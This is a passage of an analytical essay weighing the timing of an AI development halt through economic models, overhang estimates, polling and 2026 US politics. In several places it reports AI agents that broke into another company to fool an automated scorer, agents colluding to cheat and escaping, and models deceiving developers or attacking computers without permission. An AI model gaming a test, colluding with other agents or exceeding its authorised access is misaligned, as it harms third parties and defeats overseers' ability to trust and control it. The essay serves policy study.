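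Treating a loss of 100 as the death of everyone alive gives a rough sense of that number. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year delay to an AI that would have ended all death would then be a loss of about 0.8, so a loss of 2.9 corresponds to a delay of a little under four years. Few people expect AI to be that good at medicine, and a less capable AI would reduce the loss from delay. However, this estimate ignores every benefit other than saving lives, and it leaves out future generations, who would make extinction a far greater loss.

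False alarms also affect where to set the trigger. Suppose governments lower it and catch 90% of real dangers instead of 70%, but halt needlessly more often because *f* rises from 20% to 50%. In the weak case, the net benefit of preparation rises from 2.91 to 3.45. But if people get tired of false alarms and *u* drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the net benefit is only 2.76, which is lower than it was with the original trigger.

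### Models of gradual adoption

Published models are more sophisticated than this one, but most address a different question: how quickly to proceed, assuming that somebody can control the technology.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In its numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. If the disaster happens, half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage in each sector is one to five times what the technology produces there. Each year without a disaster lowers the 20% chance slightly, to about 8% after 20 years.

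The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The reason for the longer wait is that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And if most of the benefits lie in the distant future, a few years' delay at the start loses only a small part of them. If the possible damage is small, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

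These results support restricting the use of AI more than they support halting its development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, whereas a halt would stop or slow that improvement. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that if early use taught people how to use it safely, some experimentation might be worthwhile.

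*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by scaling up the technology, which is irreversible, and learning by waiting, which delays its benefits. In the model, the regulator does not know what the company has privately learned, and the company may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with a speed limit that it adjusts as it learns. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through. They argue that some restraint now preserves the option of halting later, so pacing is more than a weak substitute for a halt.

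They also think the 2023 call for a pause now "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. Their draft is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack weakened their claim about harm, but people also learned a lot from it.

### How long to delay superintelligence

Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, leaving future generations aside. In the simplest case, he compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

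This striking number depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, and on ruling out a later, safer launch. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions. If safety work gradually reduces the risk, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = ln[*p*(*m* + *g*)/(*m* − *n*)]/*g*

where *p* is the risk at the start, *g* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

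With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay under the formula is about eight months if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The best delay rises to 2.6 years if the work cuts the risk by 50% a year, but is only 1.3 years at 90% a year, because the work is soon done. At 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 80% and a 10% annual cut, the best delay would be about 14 years.

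The calculated delay is much longer if the aim is for humanity to survive, rather than for people alive today to live longer. Suppose that without superintelligence, humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, which is another invented number. Replacing *m* with that number and setting *n* to zero gives a delay of about 29 years, instead of eight months, for the same 20% starting risk and 10% annual progress. People who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree by decades about how long to wait, because they disagree about whose interests count.

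A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would cite it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the calculation represents one part of a reasonable moral view, and did not endorse it as the whole view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means nobody should quote the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk.

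Attitudes to risk matter as well. Mild risk aversion would lower Bostrom's 97% limit to about 93%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes stronger risk aversion, which it regards as realistic, and concludes that a benevolent planner would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. At that level of risk aversion, extra wealth loses its value so quickly that there is a ceiling on how much it can improve life, and no amount of it makes up for a substantial risk of losing everything. Part of the disagreement may arise because Bostrom measures benefits in years of life, while the paper measures them in consumption.

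### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet fully deployed it. Researchers could then study the dangerous system itself and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom assumes that safety research would then progress rapidly for weeks or months before slowing. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

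In another version, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80%. Such tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing between fairly safe ones. Even so, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule for launching if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly, which resembles a conditional commitment.

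*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by contrast, finds that a pause can come too late to help. Its model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan assumes, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Safety research during a pause makes every later AI less dangerous, but the current AI stays in use for longer and might cause a catastrophe in the meantime. At the start of the 18 months, a one-month pause reduces the total danger by about 8%. After about 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because the current AI is already very dangerous and there is little development left to make safer.

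A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later start does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. But if half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete in that time, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. The disagreement with Bostrom therefore depends heavily on whether safety findings from today's models will still apply to later ones. Researchers could test this now by measuring how well older safety methods work on newer models.

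Gan also describes how a lab could use a pause without falling further behind afterwards. The lab spends a year on safety research alone while its supply of chips quadruples. It can then repeat its original development schedule using one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, a loss of 13% of the value of five years' service.

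Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples of this, limiting capability research for the whole period raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the chance that a government wants to halt and can't. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a planner who can keep sectors from adopting the technology, and Gan assumes that labs follow the rules. This is equivalent to setting *r* and *u* to 1 in the simpler model above. In the weak case, preparation would then appear to prevent a loss of 11.2 instead of 3.4, which overstates the value of waiting by a factor of more than three. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing of AI, and that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to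 act on the results.

Gan also mostly leaves out rivals, representing them only by a deadline that lets the leading lab fall at most 12 months behind its original schedule. Real rivals would react to a pause. They might speed up, or they might pause as well if they could check that the leader had stopped. Companies might also hurry to finish a training run before a new limit took effect, so announcing a future halt could make the period before it more dangerous.

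Adding up everyone's gains and losses also hides how they are distributed. Bostrom notes that old and seriously ill people have more reason to want superintelligence soon than young and healthy people, who can wait longer. A halt that is best on average could still deprive some people of their only chance of a cure, and a model cannot determine whether they should have to accept that.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and this is the most important missing number. Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6% per company and to delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the main scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. It would have to accept either a longer delay or a higher risk, and might not find out which until development was well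 under way.

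## What changes while the world waits

People who would rather prepare than halt now expect that they will know more when they decide and that stopping will still be feasible. Either expectation could be wrong. Governments might wait for a warning that never comes, or get a clear one after AI development has spread too far to stop.

### Rules written too early

One reason to decide later is that nobody yet knows what to forbid. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have been terrible at predicting where technologies will go. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. They think the hands-off American approach to the early internet has held up better. They also suggest that overregulation kept nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels, and that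 the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Bad early rules matter more because regulation tends to be hard to replace. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update many of its details, but its core definitions are fixed. For instance, the act regulates AI models rather than the companies that make them. A company that modifies an existing model therefore often cannot tell whether it has made a new one, which would have to meet all the requirements itself.

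Most of these examples concern detailed rules about how people may build or use something. A halt requires less foresight because governments don't have to guess which uses will matter. They still have to separate forbidden work from permitted work, and a boundary set today may be wrong in two years. The nuclear example is more relevant to a halt because it shows that a cautious society can go without a useful technology for decades and hardly notice what it has lost.

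Winter and Bullock also give examples of institutions that reacted too slowly. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, fast enough to become nine times larger in ten years. Winter and Bullock use these cases to show why governments should prepare early, but they also give reason to doubt that a well-prepared government would recognise when to act.

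In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers argue against waiting to pause later because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They want conservative limits now so that developers don't cross a catastrophic threshold by accident. Winter and Bullock start from the same uncertainty but favour waiting, because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They call this a rough heuristic and admit that it has exceptions. Uncertainty therefore favours waiting only if AI resembles most earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute.

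### What stronger models teach

Amodei opposed the 2023 pause because he thought alignment researchers could learn about as much from the models of the time as psychologists could learn from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because investigators could read the records of hundreds of agents helping each other cheat, and no model available in 2023 could have produced anything similar.

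Stronger models are also better research assistants. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter called Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. Nick reconsidered after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers, and now thinks six extra months might decide how things turn out.

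If Amodei and Nick are right, a month of safety research is worth far more in 2026 than it was in 2023, and people who opposed the first call for a pause had a good reason. But that reason is a weaker one for continuing to wait. If researchers already have more to study than they can get through, next year's model adds little they could use in time. Amodei has drawn that conclusion and now wants to slow down.

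Amodei's comparison does not include a test for when models are good enough to study, so somebody could repeat his argument in 2029 and compare the models of 2026 to bacteria too. One reasonable test is whether models already show the behaviour that people fear, such as deceiving their developers or attacking computers without permission. Models in 2026 pass this test, while models in 2023 mostly did not.

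MIRI's draft treaty suggests a limit to this kind of learning. The drafters expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, researchers could not safely learn what matters most by waiting, because they could learn it only from such a failure.

They are also sceptical about using AI to solve alignment. The first systems that match human researchers may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly. Better ones would have a better chance, but building them means taking more of the risk the research is supposed to remove. Either kind would have to be trustworthy already, or people would need a way to get honest work out of a system that wasn't. They wrote this in 2025, before agents were as useful as Nick describes, so their doubt about ability looks weaker now, but their doubt about trust looks stronger because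 OpenAI's agents broke into another company to fool an automated scorer. Researchers who delegate safety work to such agents will often have to score it automatically too.

### Whether anyone would see the danger coming

A government that has learned a lot about AI still has to know when to act. A warning could come before a developer trains a dangerous model, or after training but before many people use it.

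MIRI's researchers think only a warning that comes before a dangerous model exists is good enough. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control what people run as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A model that can automate much of AI research is worse still, because it could find better algorithms that make up for limits on chips. On this view, if the trigger is a finished model showing a dangerous ability, the halt will already be harder by the time it starts.

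Later warnings have sometimes worked well. In April 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic discovered this before releasing the model, and the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. People who favour waiting can fairly cite this as a case where testing came in time, though only for a decision about release. Winter and Bullock add that a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning anyone, so the outcome depended on Anthropic's choice.

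Testing worked less well in July, when OpenAI's hacking test measured what its agents could do but not whom they were willing to attack. A test of ability can be accurate and still miss this kind of danger. A Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes, whom Mowshowitz quotes, writes that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

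People need forecasts to get a warning before training, and they can make them by extrapolating from past trends. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. But progress also comes in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, so a forecast based on the trend just before its invention would have been off by about two years. The drafters worry that another jump of this size could undermine an agreement with little notice.

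Forecasts of when AI research will be automated have been too vague to be much use to a government that needs a year or more to prepare. In 2025 the drafters cited independent experts whose median dates ranged from 2028 to 2033. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating it. The experts may still be right, because they were predicting something more complete than the help AI gives researchers now.

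These cases are too few to show how often tests and forecasts fail. They do suggest that developers can learn important things about a model after training it, and that nobody can yet confidently predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

Automated research would also leave less time between a warning and the danger. Suppose developers at today's pace would need 12 months to get from the first clear warning to a catastrophic system, and governments would need six months to examine the evidence, agree and act. If AI more than doubled the pace of research, governments would act too late. These numbers are invented, but the labs already move quickly compared with any government. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects that, at the current pace, new models will significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks. If a safety evaluation takes a month,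 the developer could have two newer models by the time it is finished.

### Why a halt might get harder

Many people who want an immediate halt argue that stopping would be much harder once AI can do most human work, because companies would then be giving up far more money. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market already depends on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. Many of the people who would lose money in a halt are ordinary savers, so companies lobbying against one would have plenty of allies.

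The AI industry is already spending on politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants a single federal law to override state rules on AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Greg Brockman is also one of the two people who proposed in November that labs agree on limits to AI's capabilities, which shows that somebody can support pacing in principle and still pay for campaigns against particular laws.

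A late halt would also require good judgement under commercial pressure. If a leading lab had saved its lead for a surgical pause, its managers would eventually have to choose between a certain loss of profit and a danger they could not measure. They would have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that the danger was small.

AI development might become harder to stop. An AI that speeds up safety research can also speed up capability research, and it will probably help more with capability, because progress there is easier to measure. If one person with a good model can do a job that once took a team of specialists, a secret project needs fewer people who might leak it. MIRI's draft treaty adds that chips will continue to spread, and that governments may build hidden facilities once they understand what superintelligence could do for them. It says that large secret state-run sites probably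 did not exist in 2025, but each year of waiting makes that less certain.

AI might also change society so much in the meantime that plans made today no longer fit. A government facing mass unemployment could be desperate to halt AI, or it could depend on AI companies for most of its tax revenue.

These are good arguments about money and technology, but people who make them tend to assume that the desire for a halt stays fixed while the obstacles grow. People who favour waiting reply that frightening incidents and lost jobs will make voters and politicians more willing to act, and that better tools will make acting easier. In 2026 a national election took place three months after a large incident, which provides some evidence about the political part of this reply.

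### What the Hugging Face attack changed

The clearest change was among people who run AI companies. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt to new capabilities. Calls to slow down had previously come from AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, but by the end of July founders and chief scientists were backing a way to do it.

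The attack only partly explains the shift in elite opinion. Claude Mythos had already alarmed the government in April, and Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June. Outsiders noticed how quickly opinion was moving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published rough probabilities for how the world might respond to advanced AI, revised them largely because of the employees' statement. Mowshowitz describes him as substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely.

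Public opinion hardly moved, mainly because most Americans were worried already. In February, roughly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in May and again in late July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, most adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026).

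| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | about 25% | 8% |

The fall in concern in YouGov's figures after the attack may reflect a change in the polls, which apparently offered different answers. The May figures add up to 100%, which suggests that people could not answer "not sure". In July, about 11% of people chose none of the three answers. The 63% who said AI was moving too fast in July were 71% of those who did choose one, the same share as in May.

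Quinnipiac University's polls are easier to compare. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Much of this shift therefore came before the attack, which added little to it.

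### Worry without priority

Before the attack, few voters who feared AI ranked it among their main concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished in early June. In it, 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a much higher figure. Far more people will agree that something could happen than that it is likely, so the difference between the polls doesn't show that the attack more than doubled the number of frightened people.

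In polls, more people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac University offered four options in September, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Senator Chris Van Hollen took a position that month close to that of the 30% who wanted a stop, saying he wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place".

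Support for regulation is broader. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is high agreement for a question that included a drawback, though other possible drawbacks, such as lost jobs, lower share prices or a Chinese lead, were left out. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many supporters of safety standards may therefore want protection from criminals, which a halt would provide only indirectly.

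International agreement is less popular. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI rules and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. A halt that includes China needs this kind of cooperation. It also has no obvious politician to lead it. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats to do the better job and 21% trust the Republicans.

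The attack may matter more as an example campaigners can cite than for the shock it caused. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. One message in favour of safety rules worked with men and women on both sides. It began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the agents' escape and the hacking, and only then raised future catastrophes. Before July, campaigners had no comparable event to link the familiar problems to the future ones. Focus groups are small and participants don't hear an opponent's reply, so this is better evidence about how to make the argument than about how many people would accept it.

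### The November elections

The Democrats won the November 2026 elections by a wide margin, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI does not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. About four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves at most about three in ten who chose AI or any other issue.

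Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll that seems to conflict with this, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could name several major factors, and more of them named others, including corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres. AI had probably become more important to voters since June, but comparing 56% with Jain's 6% does not measure the increase.

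The AI industry's election spending had poor results. AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million, of which Gage attributes $27.9 million to the side that wants fewer rules and $44.4 million to groups that want more. The industry lost its biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans its committees backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two populist groups succeeded in all 11 of their races. Because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, these results are weak evidence about whether the spending worked. The totals do show that companies cannot count on outspending their opponents, contrary to what the argument about lobbying assumes. However, these figures cover only election spending, and companies will have more chances to influence a bill once Congress starts writing it.

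Voters were most direct about data centres, voting against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed building one in their own community. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. If that happened, local voters would have slowed compute growth more than any national safety law has.

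Rejecting data centres would be a poor substitute for a halt. Companies could continue training on the chips they have and build new sites abroad, where American officials would have less power to close them. People who object to a noisy building nearby may also be happy for the company to build it elsewhere. The financial stakes were immediately clear, as CBS News reported that the stock market plummeted as voters rejected data centres.

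In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. The party may have to compromise to do so. The day after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need there and 11 short of the 67 a treaty needs. The president could also veto a bill. A law requiring audits or safety tests could plausibly attract enough Republicans, but the Fox News poll suggests that it would be harder to win their support for a treaty with China.

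### Growing support and spreading technology

The evidence from 2026 is stronger on whether a halt gets harder than on whether a later decision will be better informed. The evidence about warnings is limited to a few incidents and some forecasts with very wide ranges. There is much more evidence about political will, and it contradicts the claim that halting only gets harder. In the US, senior people in the industry became more willing to slow down as AI became more capable, and the voters who already wanted a slowdown elected a Congress more likely to regulate. Almost all of this evidence is American, though, and it doesn't show whether China's leaders have changed their minds.

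In its 2025 draft treaty, MIRI estimated that if the US halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Chinese companies often publish their model weights, and Axios reports that such models are closing the gap with the best American ones.

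If the gap between American and Chinese AI fell from six months to three, an American halt would gain half as much time, however many voters supported it. The gap also limits how long governments have to respond to a warning. On the 2025 estimate, a Chinese company could match a dangerous new American model within about six months and might publish the weights. A halt after the weights were published could still prevent worse systems, but it could not remove the published model.

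If Fist's rough verification system takes 12 months to set up, governments that started work only after a warning would finish about six months after the model had spread. If they had started in the summer of 2025, the system could have been ready when the Hugging Face attack made the heads of the leading labs willing to discuss slowing down.

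## What a halt now would do to later choices

Waiting may make a halt harder to carry out, but stopping too early could also leave people with fewer choices later. A badly designed halt might waste a lead, help careless developers or discredit the idea of halting, and it might end too suddenly or never end. Most of these objections date from 2023. Each depends on what the halt covers, how long it lasts and what has to happen before it ends.

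### Overhang

If companies stop training new models while chipmakers keep improving chips, the companies will have far more compute when they restart, and researchers may have developed better algorithms too. People call these unused resources an overhang. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten argued that an overhang could be dangerous, because a pause that did nothing to slow hardware would replace gradual progress with one large jump. With gradual progress, developers can find problems in weaker models before they build stronger ones.

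Estimates of the jump vary widely. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted in PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in ten years, but only 2.3-fold in three. A commenter on LessWrong imagined it growing 64-fold in three years, through three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. This is too fast, because Nvidia releases a new generation only about every two years. But a lab's total compute also grows as it buys more chips. Gan assumes that this total quadruples each year, which would also make it 64 times as large after three years.

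Gan's model, in which full-speed development takes 18 months, can show what such growth would do after a halt. Quadrupling a lab's compute doubles the speed of its research, so if compute quadruples every year, the research the lab does in *T* months is proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, or 1.83 over the full 18 months. (Better models also speed up research, but this affects every case equally.) If the lab halts for the first year while its compute quadruples, it restarts at twice the speed and finishes when 2 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83, which takes about 11 months.

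| During a 12-month halt | Compute at the restart | Months from restart to finish | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as usual | 4 times | 11 | 5 months |
| Compute grows half as fast | 2 times | 14 | 8 months |
| Compute stops growing | Unchanged | 18 | 12 months |
| Compute grows as usual, but the lab restarts with a quarter of its usual research share | 4 times | 18 | 12 months |

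In the worst case, a year's halt delays the most capable AI by only five months and squeezes 18 months of development into 11. Society would have less time to adapt to each new model, although safety researchers would have had a year to prepare.

The last two rows show how to avoid this. Governments can include chips in the halt, as PauseAI wants, or limit how much compute developers may use when they restart. The second method doesn't restrict chipmakers, but it needs a regulator who can still enforce limits after the halt ends, when companies will be impatient to use their chips.

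Including chips in the halt might also slow the accumulation of ideas, since researchers use compute to test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of slower compute growth on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does task length. In one illustrative scenario, this delays AI that can do a month's work with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined actual innovations and concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they might if regulators set them 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025. A halt at the frontier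 would therefore let many ideas accumulate even if no new chips did, so restarting in stages is safer whether or not the halt includes chips.

The jump may also be smaller than the chips would allow. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause would also reduce research, investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, though they might still want them to serve customers. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found no clear case, though a follow-up comment on it mentions land speed records as a partial exception. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have rarely frozen a technology while its main ingredients kept improving this fast.

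A six-month halt would create only a small overhang, even on Gan's assumptions. The danger is greatest if governments halt training but nothing else for several years, then lift every limit on the same day.

### Temporary halts that last

A halt could also fail by never ending. In the 2023 debate, the forecaster Matthew Barnett (who is not the Barnett of MIRI's papers) argued that a temporary AI pause might become indefinite. His examples, some of which Astral Codex Ten lists, include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. He thought nobody could prove that a new AI system was safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. Overhang would make this worse, because officials would become more afraid to lift a halt as the likely jump in capabilities grew.

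The German case supports Barnett less than it appears to. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government suspended a recent extension of German reactors' operating lives and ordered the seven oldest to shut down for three months. None restarted. That summer parliament voted to close the others in stages by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

But Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited the electricity that existing ones could produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. After the moratorium, parliament roughly restored the old timetable in an open vote that the Social Democrats and Greens supported. The moratorium gave an existing movement against nuclear power a good opportunity to win,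 rather than becoming permanent because everybody forgot to end it.

Public opinion could help keep a halt in place, since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Some of them would want to keep a halt for reasons unrelated to loss of control, such as their jobs or electricity bills. However, most want AI to slow down rather than stop, and companies would have a financial incentive worth trillions of dollars to campaign for a restart.

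Biologists once halted some of their research and later resumed most of it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. They also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Scientists there agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to its risk, but still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers learned more.

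The biologists' letter planned a meeting that could end the moratorium, and most of the people who stopped work expected to help write the rules for restarting it. Few companies had money at stake, and the scientists mostly knew one another. An AI halt would be much harder to arrange, but governments could copy the planned meeting by setting a date on which a specified body must decide what developers may resume.

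Ending a halt doesn't have to settle the argument over whether the work should continue, and people can halt the same work twice. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such work. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

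How bad a permanent halt would be depends on what would happen without more advanced AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but gave at least a 50% chance that a world without it would end up dead or in severe decline within a century. He still favoured short, carefully designed pauses. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* disputes the 50% figure, arguing that none of the dangers Alexander lists comes close to that chance of causing death or dystopia in that time. Someone who agrees with Alexander should worry a great deal about how a halt ends, and can accept a much shorter one than someone who expects the world to muddle along.

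### Halts that bind only careful developers

Holden Karnofsky, who later helped explain if-then commitments, wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause immediately. That pause would cover more capable models, the most useful chips and important improvements to algorithms. His doubts were about what people would get if they campaigned for it. Governments might stop large training runs but leave other ways of improving models alone, or write rules that only honest developers would follow. Cautious people would then leave the field while others raced ahead. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

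Karnofsky thought one kind of partial halt, a US law against training models with more compute than the largest existing ones, would probably be good even without foreign participation or limits on chips. The law would need broad public support and would last until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both views tentatively. In these examples, it matters most whether developers expect the rule to last, because a company that expects a halt to collapse will spend it preparing to restart.

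By this standard, conditions in late 2026 are mixed. The public supports safety rules, but the president could veto a bill. Over the summer, officials used executive powers that the next administration could use differently. An immediate US halt might therefore resemble Karnofsky's bad example more than his good one.

The campaign group PauseAI accepts part of this argument. It admits that politicians would probably change its proposal, and that a national or poorly enforced pause might be worse than none. It hopes to avoid this by being clear and consistent about what it wants. That seems a weak safeguard, since a campaign can be clear about wanting a treaty and still get a poorly enforced national law.

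A halt can also be partial because it covers only one stage of the work. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying one pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is short because researchers would spend the six weeks improving other things, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low. A lab could therefore truthfully announce a six-week pause in training without slowing down much.

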